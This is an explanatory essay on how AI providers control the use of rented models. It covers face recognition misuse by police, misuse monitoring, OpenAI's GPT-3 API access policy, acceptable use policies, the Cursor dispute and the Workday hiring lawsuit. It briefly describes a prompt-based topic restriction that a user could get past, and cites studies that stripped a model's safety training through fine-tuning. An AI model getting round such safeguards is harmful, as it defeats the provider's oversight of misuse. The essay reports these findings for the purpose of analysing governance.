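*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a test of Rekognition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into the service and searched them for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33 and returned 28 false matches.

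Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 of the other members. The numbers are small, so the exact ratio is not reliable.

Amazon's reply concerned the confidence threshold, the score below which the service does not report a match. The default was 80%. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) called this acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals" and some social media uses, but recommended at least 95% for the police. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018), which the company published the same day, raised the figure to 99%. Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of faces at the higher threshold and reported no misidentifications.

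Amazon's criticism is fair if the ACLU's test is taken to represent careful police work. It is weaker as a defence of the product, because the ACLU had used the default setting and Amazon had apparently not settled on its advice to the police before it replied.

A score of 99% measures how similar the software rates two faces, not the share of matches that are right, and it can be compared only with other scores from the same system. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the system to miss more real ones. Wood reported no false matches at 99% but gave no figure for missed matches.

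### What a 5% error means in a crowd

Twenty-eight false matches among 535 people is a rate of 5.2%. If police scanned the faces of 100,000 passers-by under the same conditions, they would get about 5,200 false alerts. If ten of those passers-by were wanted and the system found all ten, only about one alert in 520 would be right.

The size of the photograph collection matters as much as the quality of the software. The ACLU's test involved 535 × 25,000 comparisons, or about 13.4 million, so the software was wrong roughly once in 480,000 comparisons. That sounds excellent. But each person searched for gets a separate chance of a false match with every photograph in the collection. If p is the chance of a false match in one comparison and N is the number of photographs, the chance of at least one false match is

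P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 25,000 photographs, this gives the ACLU's 5.2%. With 300,000 photographs and the same p, it gives about 47%, so nearly half of all innocent people would match somebody. This is only a rough guide because the formula treats the comparisons as independent, but a collection may hold several pictures of one man, and some people have common-looking faces. Street cameras also take worse pictures than official photographers do, which can cause more false matches and more missed ones.

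A higher threshold lowers p and can shrink all these numbers a great deal. But Amazon left the choice of threshold to the customer.

### The customer without a threshold

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, loaded 300,000 photographs into Amazon's Rekognition. Indexing them took about three days, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. The service cost the county between $6 and $12 a month, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Hillsboro Signal's *Washington County Sheriff Office routinely uses facial recognition software to scan suspects*.

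In January 2019, just after Amazon had repeated that police should use a 99% confidence threshold, Gizmodo asked the sheriff's office whether it did. A spokesperson said the office neither set nor used a threshold. Its system showed an officer the five closest faces, however low their scores. *About-Face*, a timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, adds that Amazon had worked with the office on how to use the system. Wood then defended the arrangement, saying that people reviewed every lead, and another Amazon spokesperson said the police were willing to accept lower confidence in return for more leads. Within weeks, Amazon's published guidelines had returned to 99%.

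A detective with a blurred picture and no suspect can reasonably prefer five weak leads to none, provided that everyone treats them as weak. But such a system always produces five faces, even when the person is not in the collection. If each person appears only once, at least four of the five are innocent of that crime. Police who run identity parades are supposed to tell the witness that the culprit may be absent, so that the witness does not just pick the nearest likeness, and POGO suggests applying the same caution here.

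Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that the office also searched with artists' sketches of suspects and photographs of dead or unconscious people. A similarity score means even less for such pictures. More than 150 officers made over a thousand searches in one year, and the police credited the system with dozens of arrests. It is unknown how many leads sent them to the wrong person.

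In its January post, Amazon had also said that it suspended customers who used its services irresponsibly, and that it had received no reports of police misuse in over two years. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because someone wrongly questioned after a Rekognition search would probably not know that Amazon was involved, and the police had little reason to report themselves.

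### June 2020 and the rules since

In late May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and protests against racist policing spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reports that he also opposed using the technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020) calls IBM's decision the boldest such move yet by a large technology company.

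Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. Google had already declined to offer general face recognition as a service because of the potential for abuse.

The three companies could withdraw the service this quickly because they rented it out. But American police could still buy face recognition from specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI.

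The exact wording of the promises has mattered. In its 2020 letter, IBM gave up "general purpose" face recognition. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics platform that would include face matching for the police. IBM maintained that the contract was consistent with its promise because the system was neither general-purpose nor for mass surveillance. That may be true on a literal reading, but few people who read the letter would have expected such a contract.

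Amazon extended its pause in 2021 with no end date. Its service terms bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, but let them use it to look for missing people. Other customers can still rent face matching with an ordinary account, and the police can still use Rekognition to find objects in pictures.

Microsoft went furthest in changing how it sells the service. In June 2022 it began to require customers to apply before they could use Face to identify or verify people. They had to describe their intended use, and Microsoft would approve only certain uses, such as checking a person's identity or controlling entry to a building. Existing customers had a year to apply, and the ban on American police remained. Simple face detection, for example to blur faces in a picture, stayed open to everyone. Microsoft also withdrew the features that guessed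 a person's emotions, age and gender, including the gender feature that *Gender Shades* had tested and Microsoft had since largely repaired.

Registration would have made a difference in a case like Washington County's, because a sheriff's office would have had to state its purpose and Microsoft could have refused it or set conditions. Registration is less effective against customers who lie, or who register one use honestly and later add another. To detect these customers, a provider has to check what they do after approval.

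### Looking for misuse in the usage data

In 2020, Javadi and colleagues proposed a way to detect possible misuse of AI services that customers could start using without any vetting. One component of their design collects and summarizes the provider's logs of requests and results. A second checks the summaries against a list of misuse indicators, which are patterns that call for review but do not prove misuse.

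They give five indicators for services that handle pictures. The third column of the table is an interpretation of how much the provider would have to examine.

| Indicator | What it may suggest | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| A high rate of face requests | Surveillance of a population | Counts and times only |
| Many faces in one picture or video | Surveillance of a crowd | Number of faces returned |
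| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | Match counts, or the faces themselves |
| Many attempts to find one person | Tracking of an individual | Records of who was searched for |
| Objects on a watch list, such as placards | Screening of protests, for example | Labels returned by object recognition |

Some patterns of use are visible only across several services. A customer who uses one service to find placards and another to find faces in the same pictures may be identifying demonstrators, although either request would look ordinary by itself.

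A list like this covers only misuse somebody has thought of. Javadi and colleagues therefore add a comparison with each customer's normal pattern of use, much as network security software looks for unusual traffic. If an online shop that has only ever labelled pictures of shoes suddenly sends thousands of faces, the provider might ask why. The provider can also compare a customer with others, assuming that most behave properly. The same method might reveal customers trying to work out a model's training data from its answers, perhaps by spreading their questions over many accounts.

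Javadi and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it on real accounts. False alarms would be common. For example, a company that stores holiday photographs would set off the first three indicators because it sends many requests, with many faces per picture and many different people.

Missed cases are a more serious problem. Washington County ran about a thousand searches a year, or three a day, mostly for one person at a time, and its bill was smaller than many people's phone bills. The initial upload of 300,000 faces might have drawn attention, but the county's use was steady after that, so comparing it with past use would have shown nothing odd, even if that normal use was the problem. The most useful signal would have been the match threshold. If the setting was visible in requests, Amazon could have checked whether police accounts were asking for matches below 99%, without looking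 at any faces.

Registration would make the indicators much more informative. Suppose a customer has registered a system to let 400 employees into an office. If it searches for 50,000 different faces in a month, the provider can easily see that something is wrong.

### Legal reasons not to look

Data protection law complicates a provider's monitoring of customers in Europe. When the provider processes pictures only on a customer's instructions, the customer carries most of the legal responsibility. If the provider analyses the same pictures to find misuse, it decides for itself why and how to use them. Javadi and colleagues conclude that this would probably make it a "controller" under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, with the full set of duties and the risk of large fines.

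The regulation is stricter still about sensitive data, which includes data used to identify people by their faces. Javadi and colleagues think the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people in the pictures. But it has no contact with them, and it couldn't find out who they are without first processing the data that requires their consent. Totals, such as the number of requests per hour, are unlikely to count as personal data, so the provider can use the first indicator fairly safely. Searching for one tracked individual gives better evidence of harm but carries the most legal risk.

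The other difficulty is liability for what customers do. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that merely stored material for its users was not liable for illegal content it did not know about, but it had to act quickly once it knew. Javadi and colleagues doubted that a company selling a model's answers was passive enough to qualify for this protection. If it did qualify, monitoring customers might cost it the protection or give it knowledge it then had to act on, so they suggested that providers might prefer to "play dumb".

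The EU has since reduced this second problem. Under its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, a company does not lose the protection merely because it voluntarily investigates illegal content in good faith. But the company must still act once it knows of such content, and it is still unclear whether renting out a model counts as hosting. Javadi and colleagues also point out that a law requiring providers to monitor could solve much of the consent problem, because the data protection rules let companies process sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it with proper safeguards.

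Providers also have commercial reasons to be reluctant to monitor customers. Customers may not want a supplier studying their work, especially if the supplier also competes with them. But a scandal can damage the provider's reputation, and monitoring can help protect its models from theft. Providers of language models have since monitored their customers much more closely, as the case of an espionage campaign run through Claude will show.

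### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A 2025 case involving phone calls instead of faces tested how much a provider can see of its customers' activity. On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft's terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report.

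Microsoft had reviewed its work for the ministry before, and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms. The two reviews did not cover exactly the same question, but despite its long relationship with the customer, Microsoft did not publicly identify the problem until journalists described it.

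Smith said that for the second review, Microsoft examined its own business records, including accounts, internal documents, emails and messages between staff, but did not open the customer's files. These records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. They could not show whose voices were in the recordings or what Israeli officers did after listening to them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments to customers.

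Javadi and colleagues' design would have given Microsoft part of this earlier. The five indicators for pictures don't apply to stored audio, but comparing the customer's activity with its past use could have revealed a large rise in storage, or a new combination of storage with speech and translation services. Microsoft would then have had to interpret the change, since an army also needs a great deal of storage when it moves its archives, payroll and video training to the cloud. A sales department would welcome the increase. Microsoft's usage records became useful once the journalists had given the company a specific allegation to check.

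Microsoft could have learned more by reading the customer's files, but few governments or hospitals would rent from a company that did that whenever it chose. Asking the customer to state its purpose would have been less intrusive. Microsoft already required this of a shop that wanted to recognise its customers' faces, and it could have required the same for a very large store of intercepted calls. A secretive military customer might have refused to answer or given a false answer, but Microsoft could have treated a refusal as a reason not to sell.

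Cutting off the services had a limited effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

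## The GPT-3 API and the case for keeping models on the provider's servers

Amazon and Microsoft rented face recognition to almost anyone and added restrictions after complaints. When OpenAI began renting out its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it instead started with a limited group of approved customers and loosened the rules as it learned how people used the model.

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. If a customer sent it three product reviews labelled "happy" or "angry" and a fourth with no label, it would probably supply the missing label. OpenAI (2020) invited customers to try it on "virtually any English language task", so nobody could list in advance what customers would do with it.

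### Why OpenAI kept the weights

In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to write fake news, so it published the smaller, weaker versions first. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls model size a very imprecise way to control use, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including legitimate work. Once people had downloaded a version, OpenAI could do little about how they used it.

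OpenAI gave three reasons for renting out GPT-3 instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for research. Models of this size were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used the weights, while an API might make the models available to small ones too. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse. Because it could not predict how people would use the model, the company wrote, "it feels inherently safer" to widen access over time than to release something it could not take back.

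The point about small companies is a good argument for offering an API, but not for withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have released them as well. The remaining reasons are money and safety, the two OpenAI quoted when it later commented to a US government agency on open-weight models. Both favoured withholding the weights, so we can't tell from that decision which mattered more.

### Asking customers what they were building

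The service opened as a free two-month trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included the discussion site Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

Developers who were given access could experiment, but they had to pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI asked who the end users would be, how risky and open-ended the product was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

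In its review, OpenAI gave considerable weight to how open-ended a product was. A product that lets anyone generate large amounts of any text is about as easy to misuse as GPT-3 itself. OpenAI preferred products where a person checked the output, or where the developer limited the length, the topic or who could log in. Shevlane reports that OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and refused others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, like writing social media posts, case by case.

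Shevlane also describes how a developer could narrow GPT-3 down to a chatbot for mathematics. The developer's software puts a few sample questions and answers in front of whatever the user types. Two of the samples are mathematical questions with correct answers, and another is a question about an American presidential election, with the reply that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. The developer hopes GPT-3 will continue the pattern. Every request includes the samples, so OpenAI could in theory notice if a developer dropped them after passing the review. But the samples only make a refusal more likely, and a determined user could probably still get an answer about politics.

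By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI figures reported by VentureBeat. On 18 November 2021 the company dropped the waiting list. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more closely and a free filter to help developers catch harmful text. Anyone in a supported country could sign up and start immediately, but AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) noted that Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries excluded.

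OpenAI still reviewed products before launch and monitored their use. It also published a list of content that customers could not generate, including hate, harassment, spam, malware and political campaigning. It banned adult content because its system could not yet reliably separate harmful material from acceptable material, and it said it intended to allow more as its filters improved. The ban applied whatever the user's intentions, so a romance novelist could not use the model to write adult scenes.

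### What OpenAI feared and what it found

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which a government or political group spreads misleading material to sway the public. It had also expected people to make malware with Codex, a related model that writes computer code. The actors it stopped had purposes well beyond disinformation. Some promoted dubious medical products, and others used the model to act out racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it had sometimes responded slowly because it had no clear policy on what it was seeing.

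As an early safeguard, OpenAI also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it ran a pilot with longer texts, it found that the cap had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. OpenAI also limited requests per customer to curb spam, which unexpectedly helped customers control their spending.

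"Hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish how many accounts it had examined or how many of the offenders were spreading disinformation, though it said it was exploring ways to share such statistics. The actors it caught are also unlikely to be typical of those who tried to misuse the API. A seller of miracle pills sends thousands of similar requests and may not care about losing an account, while a competent propaganda office would try to look like a marketing agency. OpenAI's findings are therefore good evidence that it had overlooked some kinds of misuse, but much weaker evidence that influence operations were rare.

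They also support OpenAI's case for renting out its models. OpenAI guessed wrong about the danger, saw what customers actually did, and could change the rules for everyone.

### Shevlane's argument

Researchers who worried about dangerous AI in those years mostly discussed whether to publish the code, the weights or the description of a method, and what to hold back. Shevlane argues that this treats a model only as information, a file that people can copy and inspect. A model is also a tool that does useful work when it runs on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the file.

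Shevlane argues that holding back part of the file cannot allow good uses of a model while preventing bad ones. Partial disclosure often works for facts. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has without revealing where they are. But weights and code are closer to instructions, and the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. A user with too little information can't run the model at all, while a user with enough to run it can do anything the model is capable of.

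His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft thought its answers were too often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot, offensive answers included. This was a strange way to choose users, even if the people who went to that trouble were perhaps more responsible on average.

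A developer also cannot take back a model after publishing it, which matters because it is hard to predict what people will do with a new one. Recipients can share the model, so sending it only to trustworthy people works only as long as none of them passes it on. Renting avoids both problems because the provider can withdraw an ability that proves harmful and the customer has no file to share.

This seems right about weights, but a model's answers are also information, and often instructions. If GPT-3 writes working malware for a customer, OpenAI can close the account but can't recall the malware, and the customer can share it with anyone. Renting moves Shevlane's problem from the whole model to each answer. That is still a large improvement, because the provider can see which account sent a request and can refuse one request while granting the next.

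### Controls on use, and controls on copying

Shevlane divides the provider's controls into two families. One of them, use controls, determines who may use the model, for what, and with which abilities. Suppose a developer does not want its language model to diagnose patients. It could remove medical text from the training data, which builds the control into the software but would make the model useless to a medical translator. Or it could ask customers what they want the model for and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Google combined the two approaches by limiting a face recognition service to a fixed set of celebrities and restricting which customers could use it.

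The other family, controls on modification and reproduction, is meant to protect the use controls, which anyone with the weights could remove by retraining the model. So the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, guards those servers against theft, and may cap each customer's requests to make distillation (training a rival model on the answers) harder.

Some models have to run on the customer's own machine. A self-driving car, for example, can't depend on a good internet connection. Shevlane lists a few technical defences for such cases. One of them, MimosaNet, is meant to make retraining useless by adding extra weights that don't affect the model's performance unless somebody alters them, in which case performance collapses. But he thinks it is difficult to control software on somebody else's computer.

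He hoped that providers could let customers make approved changes to a rented model without handing over the weights. OpenAI was planning such a service for GPT-3, in which customers would supply examples and OpenAI would retrain the model on them, a process known as fine-tuning. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) cites several later studies in which researchers used fine-tuning through an API to remove a model's safety training. The resulting models broke their developers' rules more readily, even though the weights had never left the providers' servers.

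### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's 2021 list of banned content was an early acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do with the service. These policies spread quickly. Klyman collected policies from 30 developers, 18 that kept the weights of their main model private and 12 that published them, and counted 127 different restrictions. The table shows how many policies explicitly ban each kind of content.

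| Banned content | Policies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

Nine developers did not mention child abuse, but all 30 policies ban illegal content in general, which covers it. For the same reason, a longer list of bans is not necessarily stricter. Anthropic named 69 banned uses, OpenAI 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only six, but a general ban on breaking the law can prohibit more than dozens of specific items.

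The differences are more revealing for content that is usually legal. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restricted political content, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Only four developers mentioned material that encourages eating disorders. Two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, banned attempts to overthrow the socialist system, using wording from government rules. Klyman suspects that misinformation is more prominent than child abuse in the policies because companies consider what embarrasses them as much as what does the most harm.

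Some restrictions protect the developer's business. Six developers banned customers from training other models on their model's answers, and another 16 banned using the model to build a competing service, which also rules out such training. These restrictions appear in the same document as the safety rules, and customers can lose their accounts for breaking either.

These counts date from April 2024, and a developer can change its policy at any time. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a line that had ruled out "military and warfare" uses, so that it could work with armed forces. Large customers may also negotiate private contracts with different terms, so the public policy doesn't necessarily show what they are allowed to do.

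Enforcement is even harder to check because developers rarely disclose how they do it, according to Klyman. Outsiders can't tell how many accounts developers suspend or for what. Cloud companies complicate enforcement by renting out models from several developers. Amazon's cloud business offered models from seven developers at the time, and Anthropic's policy differed considerably from each of the others. Klyman found little evidence that such resellers enforced each developer's rules.

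The policies also place duties on people who may be unable to carry them out. A ban on generating self-harm content makes sense for someone who wants to spread it online, but it does little for a person in crisis who turns to the chatbot for help and would thereby breach the contract. Companies are more likely to comply because they have lawyers and something to lose.

### Power over customers, and the Cursor decision

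Shevlane takes seriously the objection that providers shouldn't be trusted to decide who may use their models, because they also make money from them. He replies that governments can set the rules and leave providers to apply them, as shopkeepers apply the legal drinking age. He also doubts that publishing weights would spread power in the way people assume. Users can do as they like with a published model, but they have no say in what others do with it. This freedom is also worth more to some people than to others. For example, making handcuffs widely available helps the police, who may lawfully arrest people, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

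A dispute in 2026 tested the objection. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI models rented from several developers, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. On 14 August Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which had already absorbed his AI firm xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide its coming model, Astra.

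OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explained that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. The company also wrote that more capable models gave it a new responsibility to ensure that customers used them properly.

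Those reasons are respectable, but OpenAI also had competitive ones. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that SpaceX wanted Cursor to compete with the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the withdrawal turned access to models into a "competitive instrument". Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own keys. That option made the withdrawal less disruptive, but OpenAI's answers would still have appeared in an editor that SpaceX owned.

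The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and neither company disclosed the financial terms.

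SpaceX had the same owner in December as in August. The new protections may have settled OpenAI's worry. If so, the threat to withdraw access got a customer to accept better rules, which is roughly what Shevlane would want it to do. Or OpenAI may have wanted the revenue. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that the company did not want to abandon a popular coding tool shortly before going public, and points out that OpenAI has neither explained its change of mind nor described the safeguards in any detail. Without those details, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether OpenAI made the decision for safety or commercial reasons.

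The law offered Cursor little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching between cloud companies protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Shevlane's distinction between freedom and power would not have helped much either, because Cursor wanted to offer Astra, not govern how others used it. Cursor's real protection was that it could offer competing developers' models, so losing OpenAI's would have been a serious inconvenience but probably would not have put it out of business. A customer that depends on an ability only one provider sells would be in a much weaker position.

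### Researchers outside the company

The *Gender Shades* audit of face recognition needed only ordinary photographs, but a researcher testing a language model's safeguards has to ask for things that the contract forbids. This looks like misuse to the provider, which may suspend the account. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers with acceptable use policies, which found that none fully exempted researchers.

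OpenAI set up a programme for academics in 2020. It received tens of thousands of applications, started with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Shevlane suggests going further, for example by letting researchers submit programs that examine the model's inner workings. The provider would run these programs and return the results, keeping the weights private. But it would still choose who examines its product unless governments required it to admit researchers, which Shevlane thinks they could do. Legal protection for good-faith testing would be a more modest step, but it would at least remove the fear of punishment.

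### How much time control buys

The case for keeping models on the provider's servers depends on people who can't rent a model on their own terms not being able to get one easily elsewhere. In July 2022 BigScience, an international group of researchers, published the weights of BLOOM, a language model about the same size as GPT-3. This ended OpenAI's control over who could use a model of that size, after about two years. Critics of access control argue that open-weight models now catch up with the best rented ones within months, so keeping weights private only delays misuse.

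BLOOM came with a licence that bans harmful uses, as many open-weight models do. Klyman doubts that such licences can do much against someone who intends harm. The developer can't see what happens on somebody else's computer, and it is unclear whether copyright, on which the licences rest, applies to a model's weights. The licences are more useful with companies, which tend to obey them to avoid legal trouble.

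Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models are six months behind. A provider has a new model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and it won't let strangers use the model for that. Six months later, anyone can download a model with the same ability, and can retrain it if it refuses. The critics are right that the provider's control over each ability is temporary. But by then the provider has a newer model, again six months ahead, so the defenders of access control are right that its rules still cover the most capable system available.

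The value of six months depends on the harm. Banks can repair a lot of software in that time if somebody tells them where the flaws are. Six months would help much less against a new disease, because developing and producing a vaccine could easily take longer.

A single figure for the lag can also mislead because it usually comes from general tests. An open-weight model might match a rented one on exam questions but be well behind it at breaking into a computer network, or the reverse. For access control, only the gap in the dangerous ability matters, and that is harder to measure.

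Anyone who downloads a large model also has to be able to run it. OpenAI said in 2020 that such models are expensive to run, and this applies to criminals too, although they can rent processors like everyone else. The pill sellers whom OpenAI caught in its first two years were probably looking for the easiest tool, and some of them would have given up if they had needed to run their own model. A well-funded intelligence service would not have given up. Against that kind of opponent, a provider gains only as much time as the lag lasts, and has to use that time to help the people who will be attacked. Some providers did so in 2026 by renting their newest models to approved defenders first.

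## Workday's hiring software and who answers for a rented decision

Workday, a Californian company, rents out software for personnel, payroll and purchasing. Its screening tools have one purpose, to help employers decide which job applicants to consider, whereas OpenAI could not list in advance what customers would do with GPT-3. If the screening tools put older or Black applicants at a disadvantage, courts have to decide whether to hold the employer, Workday or both responsible. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued only Workday.

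### What an employer rents

Someone who applies for a job on an employer's website may upload a résumé to a platform that Workday runs. If the employer has switched on Candidate Skills Match, the software picks out the skills in the job posting and the résumé, compares them, and shows the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Two other features come from HiredScore, a firm that Workday bought. Spotlight grades how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters.

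A single system may screen the same person for dozens of employers, so its bias can affect her more widely than a prejudiced recruiter at one employer could. Suppose ten employers, deciding independently, would each reject a qualified applicant half the time. All ten would reject her about once in 1,000 tries. If all ten follow the same program, and it scores her résumé the same way each time, the chance that all ten reject her is one in two. Real employers fall in between, because they advertise different jobs and set up the software differently.

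### Mobley's complaint

Mobley is Black and over 40, and says he has anxiety and depression. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and got none of them. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) describes one application he sent at 12:55 a.m., which was rejected within an hour. He applied for another of the jobs while already doing it as a contractor.

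Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. His résumé listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He claims that Workday's tools learned from biased data, including data about employers' existing staff, and that some applications required personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse. Workday denies discriminating against anyone, and no court has found that it did.

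### How a software company can be an employer's agent

American employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and an employer's agent can also count as an employer. In January 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not allege facts showing that Workday was any of these, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley rewrote the complaint with more detail, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him.

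Before a hearing that May, Lin sent the two sides a question, which Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes. She asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected every applicant from a historically Black college. Employers who did not know about the filter would not have discriminated on purpose, and if the law did not cover vendors, the vendor that had done so could continue.

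In July 2024 Lin let the agent theory proceed. She reasoned that rejecting applicants or moving them forward is traditionally an employer's job, so an employer that hands part of this job to another company can make that company its agent. This applied even when software did the work, because treating software differently from a human decision-maker would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, and also the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it finds jobs for people. His remaining federal claims concern disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, regardless of intent.

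Lin also limited the agent theory. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. Neither would Workday if its software only applied criteria the employer had chosen. The theory therefore depends on how much of the judging the software does itself, and a rejection in the middle of the night is weak evidence of that. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone who answers "no" to a question about a driving licence, could produce an equally fast email. Lin accepted the timing as support for Mobley's account because, at that stage, Mobley only had to make it plausible.

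### Notifying applicants over 40

Under the federal law on age discrimination, people must opt in to join a group lawsuit, so they first need to hear about it. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 16 May 2025) allowed Mobley to notify potential members. The group covers people aged 40 and over anywhere in the country who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards and were "denied employment recommendations".

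Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result must have been something other than a recommendation to hire, and the employer must have received it. An automatic rejection by Workday also counts. Workday objected that the group had no members because it recommends nobody. Lin answered with the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match and wrote that a "low" score could amount to a denied recommendation. She left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or "good" score could too.

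Workday also objected to the size of the group. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in those years, and that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that an accusation of widespread discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. She also held that members did not have to show they were qualified for the jobs. They can ask for an order stopping the practice if they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply through Workday again, though a claim for money may require more.

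The order was a limited victory, because the standard at this stage is low and its only direct effect was that people received a notice. In July 2025 Lin added applicants assessed by the HiredScore features. Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), an announcement from Mobley's lawyers, gave 7 March 2026 as the deadline for joining. More than 15,000 people joined, a tiny fraction of the number Workday had warned about.

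### The rulings of 2026

Lin opened the year by criticising the applicants' lawyers. A week before a major filing was due, they had asked for six more months, and she said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. After that, most of her rulings went against Workday. In March she held that the federal age law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claims.

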